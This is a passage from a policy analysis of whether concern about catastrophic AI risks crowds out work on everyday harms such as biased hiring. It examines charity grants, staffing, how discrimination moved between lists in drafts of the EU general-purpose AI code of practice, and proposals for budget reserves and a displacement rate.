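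One kind of risk is more likely to crowd out the other when the format limits how much can be covered, as in a minister's briefing or a company's list of its top ten risks. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so giving three to catastrophe leaves fewer for other matters. An executive order can get longer, so adding a section on biological weapons need not remove one on bias.

### Grants, budgets and staff

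The evidence on whether existential risk draws funding away from everyday harms is thin. Some of it concerns charities that work on everyday harms. If existential risk had displaced them, these charities should have struggled to raise money after spring 2023.

| Grant | Before | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years (2021) | $1.33 million over 3 years |
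| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.0 million over 3 years (2021) | $1.1 million over 2 years |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $0.2 million over 2 years (2021) | $0.35 million over 2 years |

The Ford Foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

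The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, at least for these groups, but not a slower effect, because foundations often take months to decide on a grant and may have settled some of these before the warnings appeared. The figures also do not show what the charities would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing, so their grants might have grown even faster.

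Much more money passes through the companies that build AI, but none of them appears to publish how it divides its safety staff or budget between catastrophic risks and everyday harms. There is therefore no direct evidence for either charge at these companies, where it would matter most to a risk register. Public staffing figures for regulators are not much more useful. The experts who led the drafting of the EU rules recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. These figures are only proposed, and they divide staff by unit, not by kind of risk.

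Even accurate headcounts could mislead. Suppose that two years ago the provider had ten safety staff, with four on biological misuse and six on the other three entries. It now has 20, with 14 on biological misuse and the same six on the rest. The share working on everyday harms has halved from 60% to 30%, although nobody has been moved off them. Whether biological misuse crowded them out depends on what the board would otherwise have funded. If it paid for the ten new posts only because it feared an epidemic, everyday harms lost no staff. If it would have hired ten people anyway, some of them would probably have worked on everyday harms.

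### How discrimination left the EU's required list

When one kind of risk crowds out the other through a definition, the written definition is a record of it. The clearest case is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which it defines in general terms. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that fills in the detail, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Providers can show that they comply with the Act without following the Code. Those that follow it get a presumption of compliance, according to Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Two of the three belonged to the working group, and the third helped to write the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

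From the start, the drafters had a main list of risks that every provider had to assess and a looser list of others. Discrimination was on the main list. Even for the looser list, the second draft committed providers to considering risks to fundamental rights when they looked for additional systemic risks, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*.

In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters left four risks on the main list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to the other list, which they now called optional. That list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, major accidents, the environment and democratic processes. Providers had to set risk tiers, including one for unacceptable risk, only for the four risks on the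 main list.

The drafters wrote that the risks on the optional list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI *systems* (products built on models) and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. They also relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to a model's *high-impact capabilities*, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, discrimination does not qualify, because much simpler software can cause it too.

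### The objections

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the digital rights group CDT, goes through the other laws one at a time.

| Law | Why CDT thinks it leaves a gap |
|---|---|
| AI Act, chapters on systems | Many products built on a model fall outside the strict categories, and a product's maker often cannot fix a fault in the model underneath |
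| Data protection law | Regulators decide case by case whether it covers a model at all |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and has no duties specific to fundamental rights |

CDT's case is strongest on the AI Act. A company that builds hiring software on someone else's model would have to deal with the model's bias without being able to retrain it, and under the third draft it would get little information about the training data. The Act's duties for high-risk systems also take effect later than its rules for models, so moving discrimination from the model rules to the high-risk duties delays protection as well as shifting the burden to companies that build on the models.

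CDT also disputes the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better and were also more prejudiced against it. If that result holds generally, the risk of discrimination grows with model size, but it is not necessarily specific to advanced capabilities, since small models discriminate too.

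*Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from groups including 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, responds to another argument its signatories had heard for the change. Supporters of the third draft had said that the Code should follow safety frameworks "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to deal with human rights or child sexual abuse material. By their account, the companies left these harms out of their own documents, and the drafters copied the omission into guidance on the law. Harms can be crowded out in this way even if no manager moves staff to work on other risks.

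The objections are less independent than their number suggests. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which also signed the joint letter.

The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act, from several parties, also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. They said they had never intended these assessments to be voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused the question of which models pose systemic risk with the question of which risks providers must assess. High capability is one way for a model to qualify, but once it does, its provider has to assess all the serious risks it creates, including those that come from its having so many users.

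The Act's text partly supports both sides. Its definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities, as the drafters said, but it also lists fundamental rights among the things at stake, and an explanatory passage in the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Lawmakers' later account of what they meant is useful evidence, but a court would start with the text.

Some people objected to the four remaining risks instead. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, wrote in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that cyber offence was "by far the most concrete" of the four. It thought compulsory assessment of the others would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

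### What the final Code requires

The final version of the Code, published in July 2025, partly reverses the earlier approach. The four risks, which it calls "specified" systemic risks, are still compulsory. It no longer calls the rest "optional", and providers must now follow three steps to look for other systemic risks.

1. It lists risks that its model could create, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes.
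2. It studies the nature and sources of each one. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

The provider must then take most of the same steps for a risk that gets through as it does for the four specified risks. It has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

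Providers still judge acceptability differently for the two groups of risk. For the four specified risks, a provider must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers would not suit. That flexibility makes sense for harms like biased hiring, where the useful measure is how often something goes wrong rather than how capable the model is. In both cases, the provider writes and justifies its own criteria and must leave a safety margin.

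Everyday harms are therefore likely to drop out at Step 2. The Code recognises that a risk may be worse because it grows with the number of users, triggers other risks or is hard to reverse, but it treats these as contributing features, while the test of high-impact capabilities is essential.

| Entry | Place in the Code | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Help with a biological attack | Specified risk | Compulsory, with tiers |
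| B. Wrong health advice | Falls under public health | Considered, then probably dropped, because weaker chatbots also give wrong advice |
| C. Biased hiring screening | Non-discrimination is a named example | Considered, then probably dropped, unless the provider accepts that bias grows with capability |
| D. Manipulative replies | Public mental health is a named example; "harmful manipulation" is a specified risk | Uncertain, because the specified risk concerns strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour |

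These outcomes are guesses about how a provider would apply the text. A provider that wanted to include entry C could point out that the Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk.

The drafters defended the narrow scope on grounds of capacity. They wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A small office can examine a few providers closely on four risks, or many providers superficially on twenty. Choosing the first is a decision about priorities, which the drafters made by interpreting a definition, without estimating how much harm the included and excluded risks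 might cause.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). There is still little enforcement history to show whether the Commission would accept a provider's finding that discrimination is not systemic. Its first few decisions on that point will matter more than the wording of the examples.

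### Does it always happen?

Over a single week, with a fixed staff, crowding out is unavoidable. Over several years it isn't, because budgets and laws can expand, sometimes in response to alarm about a new risk. The surveys, searches and grants all include cases in which concern about one kind of risk rose and concern about the other did not fall, so one kind does not always crowd out the other.

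The claim that the two kinds of risk "usually" help each other is not proven either, since nearly all the evidence for it concerns the public and a handful of charities. In the EU Code, one kind of risk did lose its place in a rule while the other kept it, but competition between the two was only part of the cause. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the draft said demands on AI companies needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. If the drafters mainly wanted a shorter list, discrimination may have lost its place as much for companies' convenience as because biological weapons took priority.

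Some measures also help address both kinds of risk. A provider that logs conversations securely can search them for weapons requests and for dangerous health advice. Hiring someone to build that system counts as work on both entries in the register.

### Reserved budgets and quotas

A provider that worries about crowding out can reserve part of its budget for each kind of risk. Suppose it keeps at least five of its 20 safety staff on tail risks and at least five on everyday harms, and assigns the other ten wherever they would prevent the most expected harm. Its current split of 14 and six meets both minimums, so they change nothing this year.

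The reserves limit how far managers can shift staff after a shock. If a rival's model helps somebody attempt a biological attack, managers may want 18 people on entry A, but the reserve would limit them to 15. If a newspaper reports 30 deaths from the provider's health advice, they may want everybody on entry B, but five people would still be working on entry A. The reserves help entry A most, because in any given year it will probably produce no complaint or headline that managers could use to justify its budget.

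Reserving staff for everyday harms can reduce the total expected harm prevented. Suppose each person on entry A would prevent $15 million of expected harm a year and each person on everyday harms $10 million. Keeping three people on everyday harms instead of entry A then prevents $15 million less expected harm a year (3 × $5 million). That would be a waste if the provider trusted its estimates, but its experts' estimates for entry A differ by a factor of 100, and people tend to misjudge a risk in the weeks after a disaster. The reserve keeps the provider from relying entirely on one estimate.

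A reserve can also become a maximum if managers treat five people as enough and stop asking whether the work needs ten. Teams may relabel their work to claim the protected money, for instance by presenting manipulative replies as the beginning of a slow catastrophe. The provider would need a written rule for work that addresses both kinds of risk, such as counting half of it towards each.

A quota on the list keeps a risk under discussion without fixing its budget. Senior managers often see only the top of a register. The five-by-five matrix ranked biased hiring and wrong health advice first, so a summary of its top two rows would have left out the biological attack. A rule that the summary must include at least one risk of each kind would ensure that managers saw the attack. They could still decide to spend nothing on it, but they would do so knowingly. If a ranking favoured extreme outcomes,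 the same rule would keep biased hiring in the summary.

Reserves and quotas don't help with a harm that the definitions leave out. To catch such harms, the provider needs to run an open-ended search for other risks and record the ones it rejects. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that tests AI models, follows the EU Code by combining four main categories with a search for additional systemic risks. The search would be a better safeguard if the provider had to publish its reason for rejecting each risk and outside assessors could challenge those reasons. CDT pointed out that the Code's third draft did not require outside assessors to examine any risks beyond those the provider had already chosen.

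### Data that would settle it

The most useful figure would be a displacement rate:

displacement rate = staff moved away from one kind of risk ÷ staff added to the other

If the provider adds eight people to entry A, six of them new hires and two from the health team, the rate is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. A rate of 100% would mean that everyone added to work on one kind of risk came from work on the other, and a rate of zero would mean no crowding out. To allow for posts that would have existed anyway, an analyst should compare the result with the staffing plan the provider approved beforehand.

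To test for crowding out, a company would need to record staff and spending by kind of risk for several years, including a few unplanned shocks. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a recent example. If OpenAI published which teams supplied staff for the response, outsiders could see whether its work on users' well-being slowed that autumn.

The AI Office should already be receiving much of the data needed to test for crowding out by definition. Providers that sign the Code have to send the Office a report on each model before they put it on the market, including their case for why its systemic risks are acceptable. The Office could publish, without naming any company, the number of reports in which providers identify a systemic risk beyond the specified four. If there are almost none, the critics of the third draft were right about its effect, even though the word "optional"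 was later removed. If there are many, and the providers set real limits for those risks, the Code's open search for other risks works better than the critics feared.

Researchers could also repeat the headline experiment with risk managers and officials who make the decisions. After showing participants the same kinds of headlines, they could ask them to divide 100 hours of staff time among the four entries. Giving more hours to one risk would leave fewer for the others, so the researchers could test in a single study whether attention to either kind of risk crowds out the other.
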